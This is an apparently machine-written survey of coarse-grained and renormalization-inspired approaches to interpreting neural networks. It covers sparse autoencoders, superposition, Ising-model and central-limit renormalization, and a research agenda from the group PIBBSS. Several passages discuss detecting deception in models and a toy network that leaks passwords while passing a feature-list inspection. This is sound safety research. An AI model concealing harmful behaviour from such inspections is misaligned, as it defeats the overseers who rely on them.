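# Coarse-Grained and Renormalization-Inspired Explanation of Neural Networks

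## What does it mean to explain a network from its parts, or from above?

A coarse-grained explanation accounts for a neural network's behaviour with a few summary quantities, much as temperature and pressure account for the behaviour of a gas, and leaves out most of the internal detail. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead take a network apart, look for its working parts and try to assemble them into an account of the whole. Many proponents of coarse-grained explanation are physicists, and they draw on renormalization, a family of methods for changing the scale at which a system is described. Both groups are concerned with safety, because engineers specify how a language model learns but not what it learns, and tests only show how the model behaved on the inputs someone thought to try.

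### Features, superposition and circuits

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer uses weights learned in training to turn one list of numbers into another, and these numbers are called activations. At a given point, the activations form a vector h with d entries. In Pythia-70M, a small language model that researchers often use, d is 512. In most language models, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

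A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French" or "this is a legal citation". Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations. For example, in word embeddings, the vectors that encode single words, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". But researchers use the term loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things they call features: single neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary, and nodes of a circuit.

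In large language models, neurons, meaning single entries in a layer's list, seem rarely to carry just one feature, and many respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the effect in very small networks that compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were present all the time. When features were rare, it stored extra ones, with some interference between them.

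A network gains from superposition only when most features are absent most of the time. Five directions spaced evenly in a plane are 72 degrees apart. If each represents a feature, then a feature that fires at strength 1 also registers as 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and as −0.81 on each of the other two. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the −0.81, and a small negative offset removes the 0.31. This works as long as only one feature fires at a time. If several fire together, their false readings add up.

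Superposition is still a hypothesis for large models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that neurons with several meanings can arise even when a network has enough neurons to represent each meaning separately.

Features act through circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation, made up of features or components and the connections that carry information between them to produce a particular behaviour. The standard example is a pair of attention heads, which are components that move information from one word position to another. Together, the two heads let a language model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text.

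### The sparse autoencoder

If features lie in superposition, reading off neurons will not find them, and researchers need another way to recover the directions. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network that they train on the activations of the first. It has two steps:

encoder: z = ReLU(W h + b)

decoder: ĥ = D z

The encoder turns the activation vector h into a much longer vector z, the sparse code, in which nearly every entry is zero. The decoder multiplies each non-zero entry by its own column of the dictionary D and adds the results up to give ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Each entry of the dictionary is a latent. A latent may or may not match a feature that the network itself uses. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise the loss

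L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term punishes bad reconstruction and the second, the sum of the sizes of the entries of z, punishes using many latents at once. The constant λ sets the balance. One might prefer simply to count the non-zero entries, but a count stays flat under small changes and gives training no slope to follow. Researchers also hold the columns of D at length one. Otherwise the SAE could shrink every entry of z and lengthen the columns to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the code any sparser.

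*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes one latent in its dictionary that fired on apostrophes, though other latents covered those in "I'll" and "don't". Removing the latent from the residual stream reduced the prediction of the letter "s" most, as one would expect from a detector for "let's" and possessives. To score latents in bulk, the team had a language model describe each one and then predict from that description where it would fire. On average, latents scored higher than neurons and several older decompositions, though the advantage shrank in deeper layers and was minimal in the last. The first five latents of one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match, so even a good dictionary contains latents that nobody can yet describe well.

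The dictionary is also not unique. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that SAE latents are one decomposition of the activity among others, so they are underdetermined as mechanisms.

### If one could list everything

Researchers had already hoped to list every feature of a model and check that none does harm, and SAEs, though imperfect, made this look practical. Cunningham and colleagues call this enumerative safety, in which a complete list of features yields a guarantee against dangerous behaviour such as deception. The idea comes from Elhage and colleagues, who wanted a "universal quantifier" over the basic units of a network, so that researchers could make claims about every feature and not just about every input they had tested. Part of the appeal is that someone reading a complete list would also find dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

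A footnote in the same paper describes a gap in this plan. A model that knows about the world will have a feature for deception because people write about deception, so finding that feature doesn't show that the model is deceptive. To judge that, we need to know which circuits the feature takes part in.

A list of a network's features can miss harm that comes from how the network combines them. Suppose two networks have the same two features: a = 1 if the user asks for a password, and b = 1 if the user owns the account. The first network reveals the password when ReLU(a + b − 1) is positive, and the second when ReLU(a − b) is positive. With a and b equal to 0 or 1, the first reveals passwords only to owners who ask, and the second only to non-owners who ask. An SAE would recover the same two latents from both networks. Neither list of latents would contain an entry for "leak", so both networks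 would pass an inspection based on the lists alone.

The natural reply is to list the circuits too, which stricter definitions of mechanistic explanation already require. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, requires that an explanation identify specific components, that these fit together into a circuit, and that editing them change behaviour as predicted. But the list of possible interactions is long, since 1,536 features already form 1,178,880 pairs. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) measures interactions in a dictionary layer of that size, learned by a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. It then uses these interactions to sort the features into 73 clusters, few enough for a person to work with. However, clusters of parts do not yet predict anything about the whole, and real dictionaries have millions of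 entries. Most circuit methods, as Barez and colleagues note, also explain the choice of only a single token (a word or a piece of one), while the behaviours that worry people unfold over many tokens.

### Starting from the behaviour

A coarse-grained explanation goes at the problem from the other end. One first chooses an observable, the measurable quantity that the description has to predict. One then looks for a few summary variables that suffice to predict it, and finally bounds the error that comes from leaving the rest out. In symbols, let x be the full state of the system, B(x) the observable, s(x) the summary variables and g a rule that predicts B from them. The explanation claims that

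|B(x) − g(s(x))| ≤ ε for the states x in a stated domain.

For a gas, x is the position and velocity of every molecule, and a litre of air contains about 10²² molecules. The observable is the pressure, the summary variables are the number of molecules, the temperature and the volume, and g is the ideal gas law, a one-line formula. The domain matters as much as the law, because the formula fails once the gas cools and condenses.

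Finding s and g resembles ordinary statistical work such as regression. The bound ε is harder to get because it requires a reason why the discarded detail can change the observable only slightly. Physicists call this condition separation of scales. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) make it the centre of a research agenda for neural networks. They ask for guarantees, or failing that diagnostics, of when fine-grained fluctuations can safely be left out of the description. They do not claim that networks satisfy the strict conditions under which the method works in field theory. The coarse variables of a network also have to be discovered, whereas those of a gas are already known.

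### Which end first?

Hardly anyone in the dispute opposes higher-level explanation itself. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note by one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, strongly wants it. He compares work on circuits to the study of tiny veins and asks whether a network also has something like a heart or a respiratory system. He hopes to find families of related features that would let a reader take in thousands at once. Like the physicists, he uses the example of a gas. The ideal gas law works until the gas condenses, and predicting that exception requires the finer theory. He starts at the bottom to reduce the risk of fooling himself. If researchers guess that a certain layer of an image classifier detects dog heads, they can train a probe, which is a simple classifier, on the layer's activations and will find a "dog head" signal. But the layer may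 contain only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog head very well, and the real detector may come one layer later. Someone who starts from above with a hypothesis will tend to find support for it. Olah thinks researchers can fall back on circuits to check a claim, as mathematicians can fall back on axioms without working in them every day. He acknowledges that the last step, from a complete set of features to a claim such as "a model will never lie", is vague and highly speculative.

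Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think we will never have a foundation built up from a network's parts. They observe that scientists who study complex systems begin with large-scale regularities. Meteorologists do not trace molecules, for example, and few psychologists explain a person neuron by neuron. They also argue that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could presumably have built a far smaller one. This is a fair objection to a short explanation of everything the model does, but a weaker objection to a short explanation of one observable. The gas law, for instance, is short, though nobody can reconstruct the molecules from it.

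They also cite the field's record. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months on one circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the components they found did worse when the format of the question changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind lowered the priority of its SAE work after SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Potts (2025) replies in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that success stories are multiplying fast. In any case, the SAE result is better evidence about how well SAEs work as detectors than about whether networks have parts.

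Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correlate with a trait such as honesty, and then strengthens or suppresses them. Olah warns about this kind of search with his dog example, and a pattern that steers behaviour in the tested cases may still be a proxy for something else. Hendrycks and Hiscott also observe that compressing a model into its main features loses the edge cases, where risks often arise. They make this point against mechanistic work, but it applies more strongly to their own approach, because a handful of summary variables discards far more than a dictionary of a million latents does.

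A more radical argument rests on computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if no shortcut can predict its future state, so one has to let it run to find out. Astronomers can compute the Earth's position far ahead without simulating every day in between, but ecosystems mostly lack such shortcuts. If an advanced AI acting in the world resembles an ecosystem, then even a perfect wiring diagram will not yield predictions in reasonable time, and testing the system in its actual environment works better than studying its internals. Coarse models can still make robust predictions about such a system, but these are narrow, often no more than the direction in which a quantity will move.

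The premise is an analogy, and nobody has shown that it holds for large networks. Even if it does, safety seldom requires predicting everything the system will do. For example, a program that squares its result before printing it will never print a negative number, and we can know this without following the calculation that produced the result. Running the system in its exact environment doesn't help with situations that nobody can set up in advance, and a guarantee is meant to cover those situations.

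Vaintrob (2025), in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, takes a position between the camps. He was answering another critique, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, but his reply bears on all of these. He concedes that understanding a model down to its neurons is neither likely nor desirable, but interpretability may still work because real systems tend to come in layers of scale. An engineer can predict from a bridge's rods and joints whether it will stand, because the crystal structure of the steel affects the bridge only through large-scale quantities such as strain and heat. A language model might likewise have small mechanisms for matching names, above them larger ones for grammar or for the state of a chess game, and above those some primitives of reasoning that nobody has identified. Deception would belong near the top, and if only a couple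 of such high-level behaviours were active at each token, checking every token for deception could take little work.

Vaintrob calls this a "plausible myth" and says he is not predicting it. He needs only one credible way interpretability might work to rebut the claim that it cannot, and he has provided one. He has not shown that trained networks separate into scales, and he expects a proof to be hard. He also co-wrote the agenda by Greenspan and colleagues, which sets out to look for such a proof. Much of the case for coarse-grained explanation therefore depends on whether trained networks separate into scales, which has yet to be measured. The two approaches would also support different statements about safety.

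The statement "no component does X" covers every part of the network, so supporting it requires a complete catalogue of the parts and some way to recognise harm in a part or a circuit. The statement "behaviour X stays within a bound" covers situations instead. It names an observable and a tolerance, and it requires an argument that whatever the description leaves out cannot push the observable past that tolerance. Judging by their features, "no component leaks passwords" is true of both password networks, but "strangers obtain a password in fewer than one request in a million" is true only of the first.

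## How does renormalization work in physics?

Renormalization is a method for lowering the resolution of a description step by step while keeping its large-scale predictions the same. In the 1940s, physicists first used the word for a way to remove infinite answers from the quantum theory of electrons and light. Around 1970, Kenneth Wilson and others turned it into a general account of how a description changes with scale, called the renormalization group (RG). Interpretability researchers borrow this later version because it can sometimes justify the error bound that a coarse-grained explanation needs.

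### One step and its repetition

A physical description contains variables, such as the directions in which the magnetic atoms in a piece of iron point, and couplings, the numbers that set how strongly those variables influence one another. Greenspan and colleagues divide a renormalization step into two parts. Coarse-graining removes the finest variables, either by averaging over them or by summing over all their possible values. Rescaling then changes the units so that the coarse description has the same form as the fine one and their couplings can be compared. For example, if coarse-graining removes every second atom in a row, the distance between neighbours doubles, and rescaling makes that doubled distance the new unit of length.

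The result is the old description with new couplings, g′ = R(g). Repeating the step gives a sequence of couplings, and physicists call this sequence the flow. (The word "group" is loose, since in general nobody can undo a step and recover the detail.) If the scale changes smoothly, a beta function summarises the flow:

β(g) = dg / d ln μ

Here μ is the scale of observation, usually an energy. High energies correspond to short distances, so coarse-graining means lowering μ. Where β is zero, the coupling stops changing and the description is at a fixed point, meaning that further coarse-graining leaves it unchanged.

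Near a fixed point, each step multiplies a small deviation by a constant λ. In the standard classification, given in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a deviation is relevant if |λ| is greater than 1, so it grows under repeated coarse-graining, irrelevant if |λ| is less than 1, so it shrinks, and marginal if |λ| equals 1. These terms describe only growth and shrinkage, and an irrelevant deviation can still have visible effects before it has shrunk much.

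Every description also has a cutoff, the finest scale it includes. In a crystal, the cutoff starts as the spacing between atoms, and each renormalization step increases it. Greenspan and colleagues add that a cutoff can also mark the limit of current knowledge. For example, physicists think the standard model of particle physics is the large-scale form of a theory they have not found yet.

### Sums of random variables

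The central limit theorem provides an example that needs no physics. According to the theorem, if one adds many independent random variables with the same distribution and scales the total suitably, the result follows a bell curve, or Gaussian, whatever the shape of the original distribution, as long as its variance is finite. Jona-Lasinio, in *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory*, derives the theorem by renormalization. Ashworth, Liò and Caso (2025), in *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations*, write the step as

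x′ = (x₁ + x₂) / √2

Adding the pair coarse-grains the variables by replacing two numbers with one. Dividing by √2 then rescales the sum so that its spread equals that of the old variables. After ten steps, each number represents 1,024 of the original variables.

To see what happens to the shape of the distribution, one follows its cumulants. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth how heavy its tails are compared with a Gaussian. The n-th cumulant κₙ is the n-th derivative of ln E[exp(sx)] at s = 0, where E denotes the average. For two independent variables the average of exp(s(x₁ + x₂)) is the product of two averages, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Adding two independent copies therefore doubles every cumulant. Dividing the variable by √2 multiplies the n-th cumulant by 2^(−n/2),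 so a whole step gives

κₙ′ = 2^(1−n/2) κₙ

| Cumulant | Factor per step | Factor after ten steps | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.41 | 32 | relevant |
| Variance | 1 | 1 | marginal |
| Third | 0.71 | 0.031 | irrelevant |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 0.001 | irrelevant |

A Gaussian has no cumulants beyond the second, so a Gaussian with mean zero is a fixed point. Each value of the variance gives a different fixed point, because the variance is marginal. A nonzero mean would grow with every step, so the theorem requires subtracting it at the start. The argument doesn't cover variables with infinite variance, whose sums can converge to other stable distributions that need a divisor other than √2.

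The shrinking cumulants also measure the Gaussian's error after a finite number of steps. *Renormalization-group perspective on spontaneous stochasticity* (2026) notes that the decaying modes around the Gaussian set the rate of convergence and contain the corrections to the central limit theorem. For example, the waiting time for a radioactive decay, measured in units of its mean, has a third cumulant of 2 and a fourth of 6. After ten steps, which combine 1,024 waiting times, these have fallen to 0.06 and 0.006. The Gaussian then puts the chance of a total more than two standard deviations above the mean at 2.3%, and the true value is 2.4%. For a total more than four standard deviations above the mean, the Gaussian gives about 3 in 100,000, and the true value is nearly 6 in 100,000. The Gaussian's accuracy therefore depends on the observable, because the same small cumulants hardly change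 the probability of ordinary totals but nearly double that of a rare one.

### A chain of magnets

In the Ising model, a simplified magnet, each atom has a spin σ that points up (+1) or down (−1), and neighbouring spins have lower energy when they point the same way. In one dimension the spins form a long chain. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to exp(K Σ σᵢσᵢ₊₁), where K = J/kT, J is the strength of the interaction between neighbours, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A cold chain has a large K and long stretches of aligned spins.

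The coarse-graining step removes every second spin by summing over its two possible values. Take spin 2, which sits between spins 1 and 3. The sum gives

exp(K(σ₁ + σ₃)) + exp(−K(σ₁ + σ₃)) = 2 cosh(K(σ₁ + σ₃))

This equals 2 cosh 2K if spins 1 and 3 agree and 2 if they differ. We want to replace it with a direct coupling K′ between spins 1 and 3, which would give A exp(K′) if they agree and A exp(−K′) if they differ, for some constant A. Dividing one case by the other gives exp(2K′) = cosh 2K. *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (2024) derives the same rule in a neater form:

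tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

The correlation between two neighbouring spins in a long chain, meaning the average of their product, is tanh K, and for spins r places apart it is (tanh K)^r. After the step, spins that were two places apart are neighbours, so the correlation between neighbours must be (tanh K)². The smaller chain therefore reproduces all the statistics of the remaining spins exactly, but it no longer describes the spins that the step removed.

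Starting from K = 1, successive steps give K = 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11. Since tanh K is below 1 at any temperature above zero, repeated squaring drives it toward zero, where the spins are independent. The chain therefore has no phase transition, meaning no abrupt change like the one that makes iron magnetic when it cools below a certain temperature. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* also solves the chain exactly and reaches the same conclusion.

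To find the beta function for this example, let t = tanh K. Coarse-graining by a factor ℓ turns t into t^ℓ, so t changes at the rate t ln t as ln ℓ increases. Because μ falls as ℓ rises, the rate with respect to ln μ has the opposite sign, so β(t) = −t ln t. This is zero at t = 0 and t = 1. Near t = 1, which is zero temperature, a small difference 1 − t doubles each time coarse-graining removes half the spins, so slightly warming the chain is a relevant change.

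### Why two dimensions are harder

On a square grid, we can remove every second spin, like the black squares of a chessboard. Each removed spin had four neighbours, and summing over its values gives 2 cosh(K(σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄)). This expression no longer has the form of the original model. Apart from an overall flip, the four neighbours can all agree, one can differ, or they can split two against two, with the equal spins either side by side or diagonally opposite. Matching these four cases takes four numbers, but a constant and a nearest-neighbour coupling supply only two, so we have to add a coupling L′ between diagonally opposite spins and a coupling M′ among all four.

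At the exact critical temperature of the square magnet, K is 0.441. One step turns this into K′ = 0.275, L′ = 0.137 and M′ = −0.036. The new couplings L′ and M′ are smaller than K′, but the next step must include them, and it generates couplings over longer distances and among larger groups of spins. An exact calculation would have to follow infinitely many couplings. *Drawing Scales Apart* (2021), a history of Wilson's early work, says he spent several years making sure he was not "landing [himself] in the soup" with such infinite lists.

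In practice physicists cut the list off by hand. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* keeps K and L, drops M and everything longer, and assumes that the couplings are weak. This leaves

K′ = 2K² + L and L′ = K²

These equations have a trivial fixed point with both couplings at zero and another at K = 1/3 and L = 1/9. Near the second point, one combination of the couplings grows by a factor of 1.72 per step, while another shrinks to 0.39 of its size and changes sign. The growing combination corresponds to temperature. A magnet slightly above the critical temperature flows towards independent spins and one slightly below it flows towards full alignment, so this truncated flow contains a phase transition.

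The truncation puts the critical temperature at kT = 2.55J, 12% above the 2.27J of Lars Onsager's exact solution. This estimate comes from starting the same two equations at L = 0, since the original magnet has no diagonal coupling, and finding that K has to be about 0.392 to reach the fixed point. Reading the critical temperature off the fixed point itself gives 3J, but the fixed point has a diagonal coupling, so that figure makes the truncation look worse than it is. The truncation is less accurate about how the correlation length, the distance over which spins tend to agree, grows near the critical temperature T_c. This length grows as |T − T_c|^(−ν), and the factor of 1.72 implies ν = 0.64, whereas the exact value is 1.

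We know the size of these errors because Onsager solved the model exactly; the truncated calculation would not have revealed it. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) reports that Wilson tried an approximation of this kind in 1975 and got rather poor results compared with the exact ones. Even with a sensible coarse-graining rule, then, we still have to check that the omitted couplings stay small and do not affect the ones we keep.

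### Fixed points and universality

Each step increases the spacing between sites by a factor b, so the correlation length, measured in sites, shrinks by the same factor. At a fixed point, a step changes nothing, so the correlation length must be either zero, as for independent spins, or infinite. An infinite correlation length characterizes a critical point, where patches of aligned spins exist at every size, with smaller patches inside larger ones.

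Water has a critical point too, at 647 K and high pressure, above which liquid and vapour are no longer distinct. Carbon dioxide has one at 304 K. As a fluid warms toward its critical temperature, the difference in density between its liquid and its vapour shrinks as a power of the remaining temperature gap. *Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman, 2017) reproduces a plot from 1945 in which the data for eight fluids, each scaled by its own critical temperature and density, fall on a single curve. More surprisingly, the exponent is nearly the same for magnets. Figures from 1971 give 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon and 0.315 for the three-dimensional Ising magnet, and modern values for both the fluids and the magnet are close to 0.33. The two-dimensional Ising magnet has an exponent of 1/8.

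This agreement between systems with different details is called universality, and the flow explains it. Each material is a starting point in the space of all possible couplings. Water and xenon differ in many ways, but near the critical point most of these differences lie in irrelevant directions and shrink at every step. Once an experimenter tunes the few relevant quantities, such as temperature and pressure, both fluids approach the same fixed point. The exponents depend only on how deviations grow around that point, so they are the same for both fluids. Systems that flow to the same fixed point form a universality class. In the examples that Batterman discusses, a system's class depends on the number of dimensions and on the symmetry of the quantity that changes at the transition.

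Universality covers only some of a system's properties. Adding a coupling between next-nearest neighbours does not change a magnet's critical exponents, but it does change the critical temperature, at which the magnet loses its magnetism. That temperature has to be measured or calculated from the magnet's microscopic details.

Batterman traces this behaviour to the wide range of lengths between the atomic spacing and the correlation length, none of which is special. Fluctuations occur at every length in this range, so picking one length and averaging over everything smaller would not help. Renormalization works because it removes a little detail at a time and corrects the couplings at each step.

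### Estimating an error in advance

Many effective theories have nothing to do with critical points and rely on a large gap between two scales. The decay of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, is a standard case. A muon lives for about two millionths of a second and then turns into an electron and two neutrinos. In the full theory a very heavy particle, the W boson, carries the interaction. It enters the calculation through the factor

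1/(M² − q²) = (1/M²) × (1 + q²/M² + …)

where M is the mass of the W and q² is the square of the energy and momentum that it carries, in units where the speed of light is 1. In this decay q² cannot exceed m², the square of the muon's mass. If we keep only the 1 inside the last bracket, the W disappears from the theory. What remains is an interaction in which the four particles meet at a single point, with a strength G proportional to 1/M². Leaving out the electron's small mass, the decay rate is G²m⁵/(192π³).

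The first term we dropped gives the size of the error. The muon's mass is 0.106 GeV and the W's is 80.4 GeV, so m²/M² is 1.7 parts in a million. Averaging over the ways the decay products can share the energy multiplies this by 3/5, so the error in the decay rate is about one part in a million. Photons cause a much larger correction of about 0.4%, but the effective theory includes them too, so physicists can calculate their effect without the W. To reduce the error below one part in a million, they can put the q²/M² term back.

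The domain of validity follows from the same expansion. In a collision where q is 40 GeV, q²/M² is 0.25, and the point interaction is no longer a good approximation. At lower energies it works, and using it doesn't require knowing about the W. Enrico Fermi published a theory of this kind in 1934, almost fifty years before experimenters found the W, and physicists could get G by measuring it. The error estimate assumes that the theory includes every light particle. An undiscovered particle with a mass close to the muon's could change the decay by far more than one part in a million, and the expansion in m/M would not account for that change.

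Separation of scales is most useful in this form, because the ratio of two known masses limits the effect of the missing detail before anyone compares the prediction with experiment. The truncated square magnet has no such ratio. The discarded W particle still matters, because its mass M sets the value of G and this decay would not happen without the W. The point interaction is irrelevant in the technical sense that its effects fade as the energy falls, but nothing else in the effective theory makes the muon decay. Some other couplings also shrink under the flow, but setting them to zero gives the wrong answer for the observable. Physicists call these couplings dangerously irrelevant.

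### What does it explain to show that details don't matter?

Philosophers accept these calculations but disagree about what they explain. In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) argue that a model can explain a real system without resembling it much. One of their examples is a lattice gas, a computer model in which particles hop across a hexagonal grid in one of six directions. When particles collide and their momenta cancel, they turn by 60 degrees. Averaged over thousands of particles, the motion is very much like the flow of a real fluid. In a pipe, the flow speed follows the same curve as in a real fluid, highest in the middle and falling towards the walls.

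A common explanation for why the lattice gas model can help explain how water flows, even though water molecules do not move on a hexagonal grid, is that the two share the features that matter. Particles in both respond only to their neighbours, both conserve the number of particles and their momentum, and neither has a preferred direction. Batterman and Rice think this explanation is incomplete. They argue that the model is explanatory because we can also say why all its other differences from water do not affect the flow. This requires explaining why the shared features are necessary, why the remaining details are irrelevant, and why such different systems share these features at all. They argue that renormalization provides these explanations by showing that the lattice gas and real fluids belong to the same universality class.

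Marc Lange raises three objections to this account in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”* (2015). First, if the lattice gas explains water because both belong to the same class, then water should explain the lattice gas equally well, yet no scientist explains a toy model by pointing to a real fluid. Second, he suspects that the account is a version of the view its proponents reject, since flowing to the same fixed point looks like one more shared feature. Third, he sees no need for an explanation to explain its own premises. If a symmetry explains how a fluid flows, it does so whether or not we know where the symmetry comes from.

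*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, a defence of Batterman and Rice, replies that Lange has mistaken what they want to explain. They want to explain why many different systems behave alike, which doesn't require the toy model to explain the water or the water to explain the toy model. This answers the asymmetry objection quite well, but it also narrows their claim, because explaining why fluids in general behave alike does not yet explain why a particular fluid behaves as it does.

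Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, argues that renormalization shows that details are irrelevant without showing why. Similarly, we know that the cerebellum seems to make no difference to consciousness, although it contains more neurons than the cerebral cortex, but knowing this doesn't tell us why. Povich treats renormalization as a way to find out which features an outcome depends on, and he thinks those features, rather than renormalization itself, explain the outcome.

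Povich's distinction between showing that a detail fades and explaining why seems right in general, but it is a weak objection when someone has worked out the flow by hand. For sums of random variables, the calculation gives the reason. The third cumulant has to shrink because adding two variables doubles it and rescaling divides it by 2.83. Povich allows that the line between "that" and "why" looks blurry for the lattice gas. The objection is much stronger against a purely numerical result. Someone who coarse-grains a system on a computer and watches a detail fade learns that it faded in that run, but still has no reason to expect the same under other conditions.

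The dispute also matters for how much one can learn about a system without examining its parts. Povich gives the example of liquid crystals, whose molecules are often shaped like rods. The rods tend to align in one direction, so these materials lack the symmetry of ordinary fluids and the usual flow equations need extra terms. A physicist can use renormalization to show that the absence of a preferred direction matters and that most other facts about the molecules do not, but still has to examine a given liquid to find out whether it has a preferred direction.

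## What do the renormalization programs for interpretability propose?

A physicist renormalizing a magnet already knows the finest scale (the distance between atoms), which interactions are strongest (those between nearby atoms), and which quantity to predict (the experiment determines this). Nobody knows the equivalents for a neural network. The main effort to find them began at PIBBSS, a research organisation now called Principles of Intelligence. Its researchers published most of their early plans on LessWrong, a web forum used by many people who work on AI safety.

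### From forum posts to a research division

*Renormalization Redux*, a post from early 2025, starts from a limiting case that physicists can solve. When a network's layers are infinitely wide, its neurons effectively stop interacting and can be described by the mathematics of free particles. At finite width, they interact with a strength of roughly 1/width, and the effects can build up from layer to layer. The ratio of depth to width therefore controls how far a real network departs from the solvable case. The data introduce another scale, and the authors say they are not sure how width, depth and data fit together.

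They call their approach quantum field theory, but explained in the comments that they mean its statistical version and propose nothing quantum. They don't expect large models to be near the solvable limit, because a network there can learn only correlations in its data. They hope for a series of descriptions from coarse to fine, in which something like field theory accounts for the difference between each description and the next. This already suggests a small improvement to existing methods. When researchers explain a model by its features, they usually measure only the size of the remainder the explanation leaves. The proposal is to at least fit a Gaussian to that remainder, which would also capture how the errors vary together.

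Three more posts followed on 31 March 2025. Lauren Greenspan's *Renormalization Roadmap* explained the physics and its possible uses. *Opportunity Space* (Greenspan, 2025) described four lines of research that PIBBSS wanted to support. Researchers could immediately start looking for natural scales in toy networks and building tools that extract features by renormalization. If that succeeded, they would later use a separation of scales to design safer systems and test the theory on large real-world models. PIBBSS's *Call for Collaboration* offered $5,000 to $10,000 a month for projects lasting a few months to a year, with applications due by 27 April.

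The agenda that Greenspan and colleagues published in February 2026 came out of this work. Six of its twelve authors are from universities and institutes outside the organisation. Its claims about how much of the physics will carry over are more cautious than those in the posts.

### Who does the coarse-graining?

Greenspan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of renormalization. In implicit renormalization, the network itself coarse-grains information, either during training or while it processes an input. In explicit renormalization, a tool coarse-grains the trained network so that people can read it.

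Their clearest example of the implicit kind is the diffusion model, a common type of image generator. During training, a fixed procedure adds random noise to an image in small steps until only noise is left, and the network learns to reverse each step. The noise level serves as the scale. In photographs, the power of a pattern falls roughly with the square of its spatial frequency, so broad shapes are strong and fine textures are weak, whereas the noise is equally strong at all frequencies. The noise therefore hides every pattern above a certain frequency, and quadrupling the noise power halves that frequency. Textures disappear first and the overall composition last. The model generates an image in the reverse order, settling the composition early and adding texture at the end.

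The designers of a diffusion model impose this order of noise levels, but the network learns what to represent at each level. Greenspan and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers add noise to an image and then use the model to remove it. Past a critical amount of noise, the chance of recovering an image of the same class drops sharply. Greenspan and colleagues also caution that the parallel with physics is incomplete, because a diffusion model is a trained procedure for altering samples, while a renormalization flow changes the description of a system in equilibrium.

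Language models have no built-in sequence of scales. A text's topic, speaker and setting can stay the same for pages, while its grammar changes from word to word, and predicting the next token requires tracking both. A hierarchy from slowly changing to quickly changing properties could therefore plausibly form during training. But the training objective doesn't require one, and several hierarchies could coexist in the same model.

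The standard example of explicit renormalization is the SAE. A small dictionary might contain one latent for scientists, while a larger one has separate latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. SAEs are an unusual form of coarse-graining because their code is longer than the vector it encodes and simpler only in being sparse. PIBBSS compares them to the ad hoc renormalization of the 1940s. Researchers can also cluster or prune neurons, or keep only the eigenmodes of a kernel with the largest eigenvalues. A kernel measures how similarly a network treats two inputs, and its eigenmodes are the patterns the network can learn.

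Averaging neurons in the order in which they happen to be stored would shorten a network's description but explain nothing. Explicit renormalization, done by the interpreter, should therefore follow the implicit renormalization done by the network. In the program's original picture, training takes the network from a simple representation of the data to a rich one, and an interpreter then coarse-grains the rich one into something readable. If the interpreter's path retraces the network's, the interpretation has recovered how the network built its abstractions. If not, the tool has either added human concepts or lost some of the network's own. Comparing the two paths would be a good test, but it requires a metric that PIBBSS still listed in 2025 among the things it wanted someone to develop.

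### What a scheme has to supply

Greenspan and colleagues' scheme for coarse-graining a network requires a set of features, a scale that orders them from coarse to fine, a cutoff on that scale, one or more observables, and an error budget for each observable. The scheme should return a smaller set of features, a ranking by relevance, and a bound on the effect of the neglected features.

As a made-up example, suppose a layer's activations vary independently along four directions, with variances of 100, 25, 1 and 0.01. The observable is a score that adds up the four coordinates, the features are the directions, and variance serves as the scale. The score has a variance of 126.01, so it typically varies by about 11. A cutoff at a variance of 10 keeps the first two directions and leaves a typical error of about 1. If the error budget is 0.2, we have to lower the cutoff to keep the third direction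 too, which reduces the typical error to 0.1.

Suppose the next layer multiplies the last coordinate by 50 before adding it. That coordinate then contributes 50² × 0.01 = 25 to the variance of the score, as much as the second direction. Ranking by variance still puts it last, so the scheme discards it and makes a typical error of 5. This is why Greenspan and colleagues insist that relevance depends on the observable, so a feature can be relevant to one behaviour and irrelevant to another. They also want a worst-case bound, which even a correct figure for the typical error would not provide.

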